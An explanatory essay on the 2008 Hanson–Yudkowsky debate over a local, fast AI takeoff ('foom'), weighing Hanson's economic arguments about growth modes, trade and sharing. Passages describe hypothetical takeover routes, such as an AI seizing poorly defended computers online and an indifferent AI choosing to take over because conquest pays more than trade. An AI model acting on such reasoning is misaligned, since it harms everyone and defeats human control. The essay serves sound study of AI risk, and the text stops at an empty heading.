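# Robin Hanson's case against a local fast AI takeoff in 2008, and how it has held up

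## The 2008 debate and the claim in dispute

In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, a 2008 exchange of blog posts, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff, the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project was likely to produce a system able to redesign itself, and that such a system could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson considered this very improbable. He also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but through a global takeoff, in which many projects and the economy around them speed up together. Both men called Yudkowsky's scenario "foom," meaning a local takeoff that lasts weeks or less and is driven by the AI improving itself.

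The answer affects what people should prepare for. If one system may come to dominate all others, its goals matter more than almost anything else about it, and its builders may not get a second attempt. If many systems of similar strength arrive together, they will need to keep the peace among themselves, and Hanson expected that property rights, contracts and insurance would still do much to maintain that peace.

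### The participants and the record

In 2008 Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but in the debate he relied mainly on what economists had learned about growth and innovation. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His central concern was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would stay good for people however capable it became. The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued in alternating posts and in the comments.

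*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects more than fifty of these posts. Its first direct exchange was on 23 June 2008, when Yudkowsky explained why he distrusted forecasts drawn from past growth rates and Hanson replied. The main series began on 12 November with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", a thought experiment about a company that plans to improve its own tools in private until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. On 10 and 11 December, Hanson reviewed what he took to be Yudkowsky's core argument, and Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. Between the November and December posts, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, contributed two guest posts on brain emulation, and the economist James Miller contributed one called "Billion Dollar Bots".

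Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion concerned an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of smart machines building ever smarter ones. They debated whether its first movers would soon control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson (2011) reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with 20 fewer people taking a side. Hanson put little weight on his win, since contrarians usually gain votes at such events. The wording of the motion is more useful than the tally because it isolates the question of how much of the gain goes to the first movers.

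MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the book, which is the standard edition of the debate. It ends with a long technical report by Yudkowsky. It also includes two of Hanson's later restatements, from 2011 and 2013, but nothing of similar length by him. Kaj Sotala wrote a 56-page summary of the debate. According to the community site LessWrong, to which Yudkowsky moved after Overcoming Bias, Luke Muehlhauser asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012, and Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014, after the book had appeared. The statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the whole volume in October 2013 in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Haggstrom 2013). He called Sotala's summary competent and fair. He said he did not know who was right on the main question, though he had found Yudkowsky's arguments somewhat more convincing through most of the book.

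### What foom means

Yudkowsky defined his claim most clearly in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December 2008. He thought a fast, local increase in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Foom" meant that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and able to produce, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades. In the rest of the post, he attributed this rise to an AI rewriting its own thinking. The claim therefore has four parts (speed, locality, self-improvement as the cause, and overwhelming power as the result), some of which could turn out true and others false.

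Hanson and Yudkowsky at first had different claims about speed in mind. Hanson took the claim to be that an AI would grow in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant its capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, at a rate of about one every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right except for the very last stretch. He had in mind some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement, followed by mature nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision) and further growth.

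The next day he also loosened the time limit. A week is a long time for a computer: a processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, and about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years. He wrote that a foom lasting two years would still be enough for his argument. This makes the claim harder to test, because a two-year takeoff falls outside his own definition of "fast" but he would not count it as a defeat. Gradual progress before the critical point is also compatible with his view, because he measured the time only from that point.

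Yudkowsky observed that most critics objected to "fast" whereas Hanson objected to "local", and on 7 December Hanson agreed that this seemed to be the real sticking point. Yudkowsky's side imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed for the Jane Street debate. In this scenario, a small team writes a program that then advances mostly by its own efforts. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might still use outside resources, such as poorly defended computers it seized over the internet or custom proteins it ordered from a laboratory by post, but it would not need a steady supply of other people's improvements. Hanson instead asked readers to imagine a large community of developers who follow common standards and share most of what their systems know. In that world the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of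 the others.

In response to a question from the Jane Street audience, both debaters agreed that a faster rise is more likely to be local if the pace of everything else stays the same. But Hanson added that only relative speed matters, since a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. The value of a developer's lead over its rivals likewise depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A six-month lead could decide the outcome of a three-week takeoff but would mean little in one that took fifteen years.

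The proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that makes AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an example. Suppose programmers ask an AI to find a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old method. If it succeeds, it can install the new method in itself and approach the next problem with a better mind. He insisted that this differs in kind from earlier human progress, because people who invented farming or science went on thinking with the same brains. The causal claim can be false even if the others are true, since a company might pull far ahead simply by buying more computers than its competitors could afford. Self-improvement could also happen without a local winner, if AI systems sped up AI research at twenty firms at once.

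The last part, overwhelming power, is the reason the debate matters to people outside the field. Hanson measured power by a system's total capacity to get things done, something like its economic output. There are close to ten billion people, so on this measure an AI that could take over the world would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person. Yudkowsky thought in terms of technology instead and expected the AI to reach nanotechnology early. He also pointed out, in reply to Hanson's post of 7 December, that humans could lose control without any local takeoff. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. Hanson responded that AIs would hesitate to destroy institutions they themselves depended on. A finding that AI developers stay close together would count against foom, but it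 would not settle whether humans could lose control to AIs as a group.

### Common ground and the stated odds

In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November 2008, Hanson listed points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that both thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century, though progress up to then did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They also agreed that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. The list does not include faster growth, but both men predicted it elsewhere. Hanson expected the next great transition to cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky refused to give numbers, but held that replacing human engineers with better-designed minds running a million times faster must speed up technological progress.

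They differed modestly on the route. Hanson expected whole-brain emulation to come first, in perhaps two to six decades. This means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Yudkowsky expected the first success to come from what Hanson called hand-coding, in which programmers write an intelligent system directly, with the help of a few big insights and many little ones.

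Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%. In his reply under the post, Yudkowsky credited the idea to Good rather than himself and did not dispute the 10% figure. That figure may well be too low, since two weeks later he was calling a fast, local rise "likely".

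Hanson's own figure is the probability of a narrow event, in which a lone, hand-coded AI rises without warning. Each of these conditions lowers the probability. When asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern behind his growth forecast broke down, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. So he must have thought that most of the ways he could be wrong about growth still did not lead to foom. At Jane Street he repeated that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the possibility. He objected to treating it as the main scenario while others, such as brain emulation, got less attention than they deserved.

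### Terms for the later evidence

Most of the evidence on the four parts of the claim dates from after 2008, and much of it concerns a kind of AI that played little part in the debate.

The *doubling time* of a quantity is how long it takes to double when it grows at a steady rate. In years, it is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. During the debate, Yudkowsky assumed that the world economy doubled about every sixteen years, or grew a little over 4% a year. An economy that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year.

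A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Programmers choose the layout, then train the network rather than writing its skills by hand. They show it examples, measure its error, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this a vast number of times. What the network learns is stored in its weights.

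A *large language model* is a large neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, write programs and work through problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this type. These models fit neither route on Hanson's list very well. Their developers don't copy anyone's brain, and although they write the training procedure by hand, the models learn their abilities from data.

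*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Since operations require chips, electricity and time, training compute is also a rough guide to how much a developer has spent.

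An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer often keeps the training data and code secret. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the models. This difference matters for locality because a rival who can download a finished model gets the result of the training without paying for it.

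## Hanson's case from the history of growth and innovation

Hanson's argument against foom began with economic history. In June 2008, five months before the main debate, he published a short blog post called *Outside View of Singularity*, in which "singularity" meant a sudden break with earlier growth. Most writers took what psychologists call an inside view, imagining in detail how such a break might unfold. Hanson thought errors accumulate quickly when people reason this way. He preferred an outside view, which starts from statistics on similar past events. The events he used were the few times growth had moved to a much faster steady rate, and he called the era after each one a growth mode.

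### Growth modes and their arithmetic

Hanson explained his figures the same month in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. For the foraging era, he used population in place of output. The number of human ancestors rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 250,000 years. The farming population that appeared about 10,000 years ago doubled about every 900 years. Within the past few centuries, the doubling time of world output fell towards 15 years.

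| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

If the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those ratios gives a new one of three weeks to three months. Hanson predicted "a week to a month", which is about three times faster than his ratios imply. His estimates had also shifted over the years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) thought a mode that doubled in days might appear within a century, though he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests"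 this.

The change could be quick. If it were as gradual, relative to the growth rates involved, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend. Two years later it might have grown a millionfold. The economy had already doubled more times in the industrial era than in either the foraging or the farming era, so by that comparison the transition was overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans, which Hanson considered more speculative, suggested a date around 2075.

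He thought machine intelligence was the most plausible cause because human labour is the largest input to the economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, then less than a tenth of American output. Factories could produce machine workers much faster than people can raise and train children. The cost of those workers would also fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. Hanson noted that machines would not have to keep getting smarter for this to happen, only match people at most mental work, so his fast-growth scenario does not depend on recursive self-improvement.

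Yudkowsky objected that a single doubling time could not fit every possible cause. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a month was far too slow if it were a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, meaning that it averaged over the possible innovations.

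The pattern also rests on very few cases. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page on LessWrong, Holtz asked how anyone could derive a law from two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and that a forecast of transitions needs some model. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which doublings slowed again to 20 years or more. On this reading, growth accelerated fairly continuously until the 1970s instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. The evidence may be too poor to decide between the two models. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had written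 a technical paper on long-run growth called the data so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

Hanson's figures are therefore a reason to take seriously the possibility of much faster growth, but they are a poor basis for predicting how fast it would be or when it would start. They also don't show who would benefit.

### Fast growth without a local winner

Hanson accepted that the whole economy might come to double every month, but he denied that one machine or team would capture most of the growth. In *Outside View of Singularity* he argued that early adopters had gained less, relative to everyone else, with each new growth mode. He therefore expected moderate inequality in the next one and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

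He gave three possible reasons for the trend. Fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a family or group with an advantage has less time to outbreed others before the others catch up. People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its discoverers displacing everyone else. Economies also depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a lot on outsiders.

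The point about generations may not carry over to AI, and Hanson said it was sensitive to generation times. A human generation is longer than the industrial economy's doubling time. If software could copy itself in an hour, about 700 generations would fit into a one-month doubling time. The other two reasons depend on how freely AI developers share and trade, which the history of farming and industry cannot settle.

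### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson next considered feedback among tools, where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When such a circle is short and strong, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson thought these bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool, the imaginary firm he used to open the main debate, plans to create such a burst in private, selling at most a few minor patents until its costs are low enough to beat its competitors. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI was more believable than this business plan.

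Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed that computers could help people build better tools for thinking, including better computer tools. His team developed a working system for publishing linked text, the idea behind the web. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, email and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century unusually early and had a skilled team working on the right kind of feedback. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have changed this, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

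Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", using a quantity he called *k*, roughly the amount of further improvement that each improvement sets off. The day before, he had illustrated it with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before (*k* = 0.2), the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. If *k* were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

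On Yudkowsky's account, Engelbart's *k* was far below 1. His tools made it easier to type and rearrange ideas, but they didn't help the brain with the hard work of having them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. His team also relied on the rest of the world for chips, electricity and most of its software. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50% speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work done outside the firm.

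Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in the comments about the size of these effects. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than 1950s equipment did, especially at creating better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind, when many innovations widen the range of things people can improve. Yudkowsky replied that gains count only if they go back into making still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

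Yudkowsky's reply answers the comparison with Engelbart, whose failure is weak evidence about a machine that can do the research itself. The comparison was loose anyway, since Engelbart neither kept his tools secret nor tried to overtake the world. But in his explanation, Yudkowsky concedes much of Hanson's broader point, that a small team gets nearly all its progress from other people. To escape that limit, an AI would have to replace most of the outside world's contribution before rival projects had similar AIs. Yudkowsky stated this condition without showing that one project was likely to meet it first. His percentages were also guesses, and he admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper.

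### Many small insights and many modules

Hanson applied his claim about small insights to innovation in general. He wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that a tractor can have thousands of parts, each dependent on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and further gains in the same part add less. Most improvements come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. He therefore expected larger systems to improve more smoothly than small ones, and the world economy most smoothly of all. He noted that no single technology had left a visible mark on world growth between 1950 and 2003.

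Hanson's account of farming shows how he reconciled this with growth modes, in which a few rare innovations suddenly speed up economic growth. He thought people had slowly learned more about plants and animals until they knew enough to stay in one place. Industry likewise had to wait until the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. On this view, many small gains can lead to an abrupt change once they pass a threshold. AI could cross a similar threshold, but Hanson expected the knowledge behind it to be spread across many people and firms.

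Hanson was still making this case in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He discussed how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much it depends on a few large advances. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. In the record of the best locomotive at each date, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Citations are weak evidence here because they measure how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves a working system. Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

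In 2014 he had applied the same reasoning directly to intelligence, in response to *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a single project whose AI outgrows the world. Hanson defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. People do these tasks with a large collection of mental modules, parts of the mind that evolution has tuned for particular jobs, and most tasks need several modules at once. A machine that could innovate well across many fields would probably need thousands of good modules, and one that was far better at it would need better versions of nearly all of them, so there would be no single place to improve intelligence. Hanson thought this was too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.

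He also asked how such a project could out-innovate everyone else combined. If better software helps to write better software, outsiders benefit from that feedback too. A project that hides its advances may stop others from building on them, but it also gives up the revenue it could have used to grow.

Hanson compared the mistake to one that someone might have made in the year 1000. This person, told that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square until everyone bowed down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. The analogy is a good argument against a lone inventor taking over, but it is less reassuring about large groups, because Western Europe used industry to dominate much of the world. Whether an AI company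 is more like the blacksmith or more like Western Europe depends on how much of the necessary work it can do in-house.

In the same piece Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. These dates look much too late now that language models write programs and work through difficult problems. His long timelines and his argument about locality both came from the view that programmers must build up skills piece by piece, though the argument did not require AI to arrive slowly. Large language models do not fit that view well, since one training run can improve many skills together.

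### The dispute over abstractions

These arguments rested on a disagreement about how to reason about something that has never happened. Hanson wanted to use abstractions, simplified descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. He gave the example of a hammer, whose weight and length help to predict how hard it will hit, while its colour and texture matter if someone plans to hang it on a wall. No description is the deep or correct one for every purpose. Economists had spent decades testing their descriptions of growth and innovation on many different cases, so Hanson thought those descriptions were the best available for AI. In "Test Near, Apply Far", he warned that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them where evidence is plentiful before applying them to the distant future.

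Yudkowsky replied that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI together as "transitions" already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion. He wanted to look instead at what caused each trend. Past growth in computing power, for example, depended on human engineers who all thought at about the same speed, so he saw no reason to expect the trend to hold once much faster minds replaced them. He called this approach a "weak inside view", because it supported only rough conclusions.

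Hanson tried to check that approach against history. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when an innovation changes the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought. Hanson inferred that the largest jumps in growth should coincide with such innovations, and found little sign of it. Farming and industry had raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and it did little to help grow crops. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about how quickly better designs appear, which population figures may not reflect. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may leave fewer wolves alive. The distinction is fair, but it rules out using the best historical numbers to test Yudkowsky's theory.

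Yudkowsky's strongest counterexample was the first replicator, the self-copying molecule or set of molecules that started life on Earth. For billions of years before it, no process in the universe had improved designs by keeping what worked and varying it. No pattern in the earlier history of stars and planets would have led an observer to expect animals. When Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have applied to the arrival of human intelligence, Hanson conceded that observers limited to earlier evidence might not have done "a decent job".

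That concession shows that well-tested abstractions can miss the most important events, but not that AI will be one of them or that Yudkowsky's method would have done better. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had watched the first replicator form, he might have expected it to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

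## Hanson's case from trade, copying and competition

In 2014, Hanson asked Bostrom how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when better software also helps outsiders write more software. His arguments about trade and competition lead back to this question.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a curve of one system's ability rising past two flat lines, one for a single person with the usual modern tools and one for humanity as a whole. Hanson pointed out that those tools include all the software on sale, so the flat lines meant that everyone else's tools hardly improved while the system improved rapidly. Bostrom also listed advantages that digital minds have over human ones, but Hanson replied that all software has them.

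A project that keeps its advances secret gives up the income from selling them, and if it cuts itself off completely, it also loses everyone else's innovations. Suppose a project does 1% of the useful research in its field. If it reads everything and publishes nothing, it can use all of the field's work while its rivals can use 99%, an edge of about 1%. If it also stops using outside work, it has only its own 1% and would have to become 99 times as productive to keep pace.

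Secrecy costs a company less than this if it can earn money without revealing its methods, as the developers of closed models do, although rivals can still study and imitate a model that is on sale. Hanson also made his question conditional on feedback working nearly as strongly outside the project as inside. A company that used its best model for its own research and sold only weaker ones would not meet that condition.

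### What lets one competitor outpace the rest

Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed possible sources of such an advantage in November 2008. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how far the best product beats the others. The larger the likely gap, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. He listed fifteen factors that affect the gap, some of them taken from Yudkowsky's comments.

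| Factor | How it works | Effect on the winner's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Some competitors have far more money, staff or equipment | Wider |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins bring resources for the next round | Wider |
| Grab it first | Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Wider |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares results | Wider |
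| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider |
| Legal barriers | The law stops competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Wider |
| Quality sensitivity | Small differences in quality may decide who gets the customers | Wider if demand is sensitive |
| Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Unclear: the most popular product need not be the best |
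| Competitor count | More firms take part | Narrower over the runner-up, wider over the average |
| Sharing deals | Firms own parts of each other, form a cooperative or share values | Mixed: they mind losing less, but share more information |
| Interdependence | Firms need each other's inputs, so a winner's suppliers also gain | Narrower |
| Information leaks | Competitors learn about the best design and copy it | Narrower |
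| Shared standards | Similar designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrower |
| Antitrust | Society limits how much a few firms can win | Narrower |
| Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to a different niche | More competitors survive |

The first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Hanson thought winners' advantages had shrunk since then mainly because information leaked more easily, helped by shared standards. He advised anyone who feared a single dominant competitor to encourage the factors that narrow the gap, although a wider gap also tends to produce a better winner. He gave the factors no weights, so nobody can add them up to get a forecast, and in AI several factors widen the gap while several others narrow it. For example, developers spend heavily before they release anything, which widens it, but they also read each other's papers, which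 narrows it.

Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and suggested additions. One was "structure variance", meaning that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance and find it harder to share standards. He expected developers with similar values to share more, especially if they did not think everything depended on finishing first. Engelbart, for instance, had good reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists. He also observed that many people can use the same good design, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

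The addition Yudkowsky cared about most was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better lawnmower does little to help its maker design another one, while a better computer chip does help, though the maker may first have to build a new factory. An AI that improved its own code could use the improvement at once. In a later post, Yudkowsky imagined emulated researchers running ten thousand times faster than people, for whom a fifty-minute lead would equal almost a year of work. He thought recursivity, together with structure variance and cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

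Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams making tools. The concept is clear enough, but it doesn't produce a local winner by itself, since every competitor may be improving itself equally fast. The outcome depends on whether each gain leads to the next faster than rivals can copy it. If a gain takes a week to leak, rivals can keep up when the next one takes a month to produce, but not when it takes an hour.

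### Self-sufficiency and the perfect city

On 27 November 2008 Hanson posted extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he had written in 1999 about autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He thought futurists consistently expected too much self-sufficiency because people still picture their ideal community as a small tribe that makes everything it needs. His examples included space colonies that live off their own resources and factories that build anything on the spot from raw atoms. He noted that self-sufficient colonies would be easier to found under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet few people seem interested.

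He put local takeoff on the same list. It requires a field of technology in which progress depends only on advances within that field, and in which a small group can keep making those advances at will. Progress in that field must also be enough to take over the world. Hanson granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that trade were improving too and remained far ahead.

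In the comments, Hanson distinguished automation from self-sufficiency, since each group might automate one part of production and trade with the rest. Yudkowsky replied that sending data across the world costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does most of its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialists. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were both old enough to be well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew how those conditions would change. The computer shows that some tasks stay local even when trade is cheap, but its chips come from a long international supply chain, which fits Hanson's view better.

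Hanson also wrote in his 1999 essay that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. Large language models make this look doubtful, since conversation was one of the first things they did well.

In "Is the City-ularity Near?", posted in February 2010 and later added to the book, Hanson mocked the idea that one brilliant theory could transform a complex system. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson reckoned that this was over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries, though his figures give closer to 27%. People pay so much mainly to be near the other people there, and nobody fully understands why the city works so well. In his parody, some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory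 of cities, build a perfect city, earn trillions from it, use the money to improve the theory, and finally buy a war machine that enslaves everyone else.

Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign all at once. One weakness of the comparison is that planners can't build a thousand trial cities and keep the best, whereas AI developers can test many versions of a program cheaply. New York is also an awkward example for an argument against concentration, because it depends on trade with the whole world and yet a large share of the gains ended up there.

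### Trading knowledge between AIs

Sharing narrows the gap only if one AI can use what another has learned, and Yudkowsky doubted that this would be easy. In 2008 nobody writing a chess program or a new method of data analysis could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it in. Two AIs of different design seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and would in effect think in different languages. It would usually be easier to give a new system some standard examples and let it learn everything from scratch. He had seen many designs at conferences on general AI and could hardly imagine any two of them trading knowledge directly.

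Hanson responded on 6 December with "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies tend to arrive in a confusing variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and later settle into the one that seems obvious in hindsight. He expected conference speakers, as visionaries, to have incompatible designs, but said companies selling software try much harder to follow common standards. Once standards exist, he argued, loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements. He thought a common store of knowledge might come from Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give computers a vast collection of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky considered almost everything in Cyc fake knowledge because it consisted of English words arranged in data structures with no understanding behind them.

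The next day, Hanson explained why this mattered so much for locality. He distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the knowledge and small, well-tuned parts inside it). Developers with similar architectures can pass content around, so nobody gets far ahead if AI improves mainly by accumulating it. But a team with several insights into architecture can pull away if such insights are the main source of improvement. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson still thought far too little for a takeover. In his view, AI researchers were recycling a few architectures and neglecting content.

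The history of language models supports Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much closer to that than he expected, and they learned from ordinary text rather than a hand-built collection such as Cyc. But he also told Yudkowsky that a successful AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on a large part of human writing fits that description well. Yudkowsky was right that two networks of different design cannot simply merge what they have learned. But they can exchange text, and their developers can train them on the same documents, so much of the trade he considered difficult does not need a shared internal language.

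Yudkowsky also feared that AIs as a group would leave people behind. Trade among AIs would not prevent this, because nobody can install a software improvement in a human brain.

### Races and total war

In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, Hanson discussed how developers might behave. Yudkowsky had described a team that gets working brain emulations a day before its rivals and doesn't dare share them, because some partner might be holding back a trick that runs them ten times faster. Shulman had added that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would almost certainly nationalise a company with such a lead. Hanson objected that people can frame any new technology this way. If each side believes that the other wants total victory, both will stop sharing and put everything into winning, making the belief true. He hoped firms would instead pursue profits and come to depend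 on one another because each expected the others to do the same. He added that governments have long wasted money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" and preferred to speak of a winner-take-all technology. He argued that whether a technology is winner-take-all depends mainly on the technology itself. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even when developers share nothing. When progress is steeper, one developer will pull ahead if they all keep their work private, but not if they trade. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can occur only in this second case. If progress comes in sudden jumps, or is naturally hard to share, someone will eventually get the option of taking over despite everyone's efforts to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second case and AI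 to the third.

He also expected an AI indifferent to people to use such an option. If trading was worth 10 units to it and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, it would take over. Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight. But this does not explain how the AI got so far ahead, and Hanson wrote that anyone who thought AI was more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed a very good argument.

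He also suggested ways to keep a race between AI developers under control. Developers who feared that someone else would win could exchange shares, so that each would profit from another's success, or agree to share certain kinds of information. They could also be required to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs caused, as he thought owners of dangerous dogs should be. Insurers would then have a reason to demand tests and slow development down. These measures suit a race whose outcome depends on sharing, but they would be of little use if an AI became too powerful for courts and insurers to restrain.

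### The exception for brain emulation

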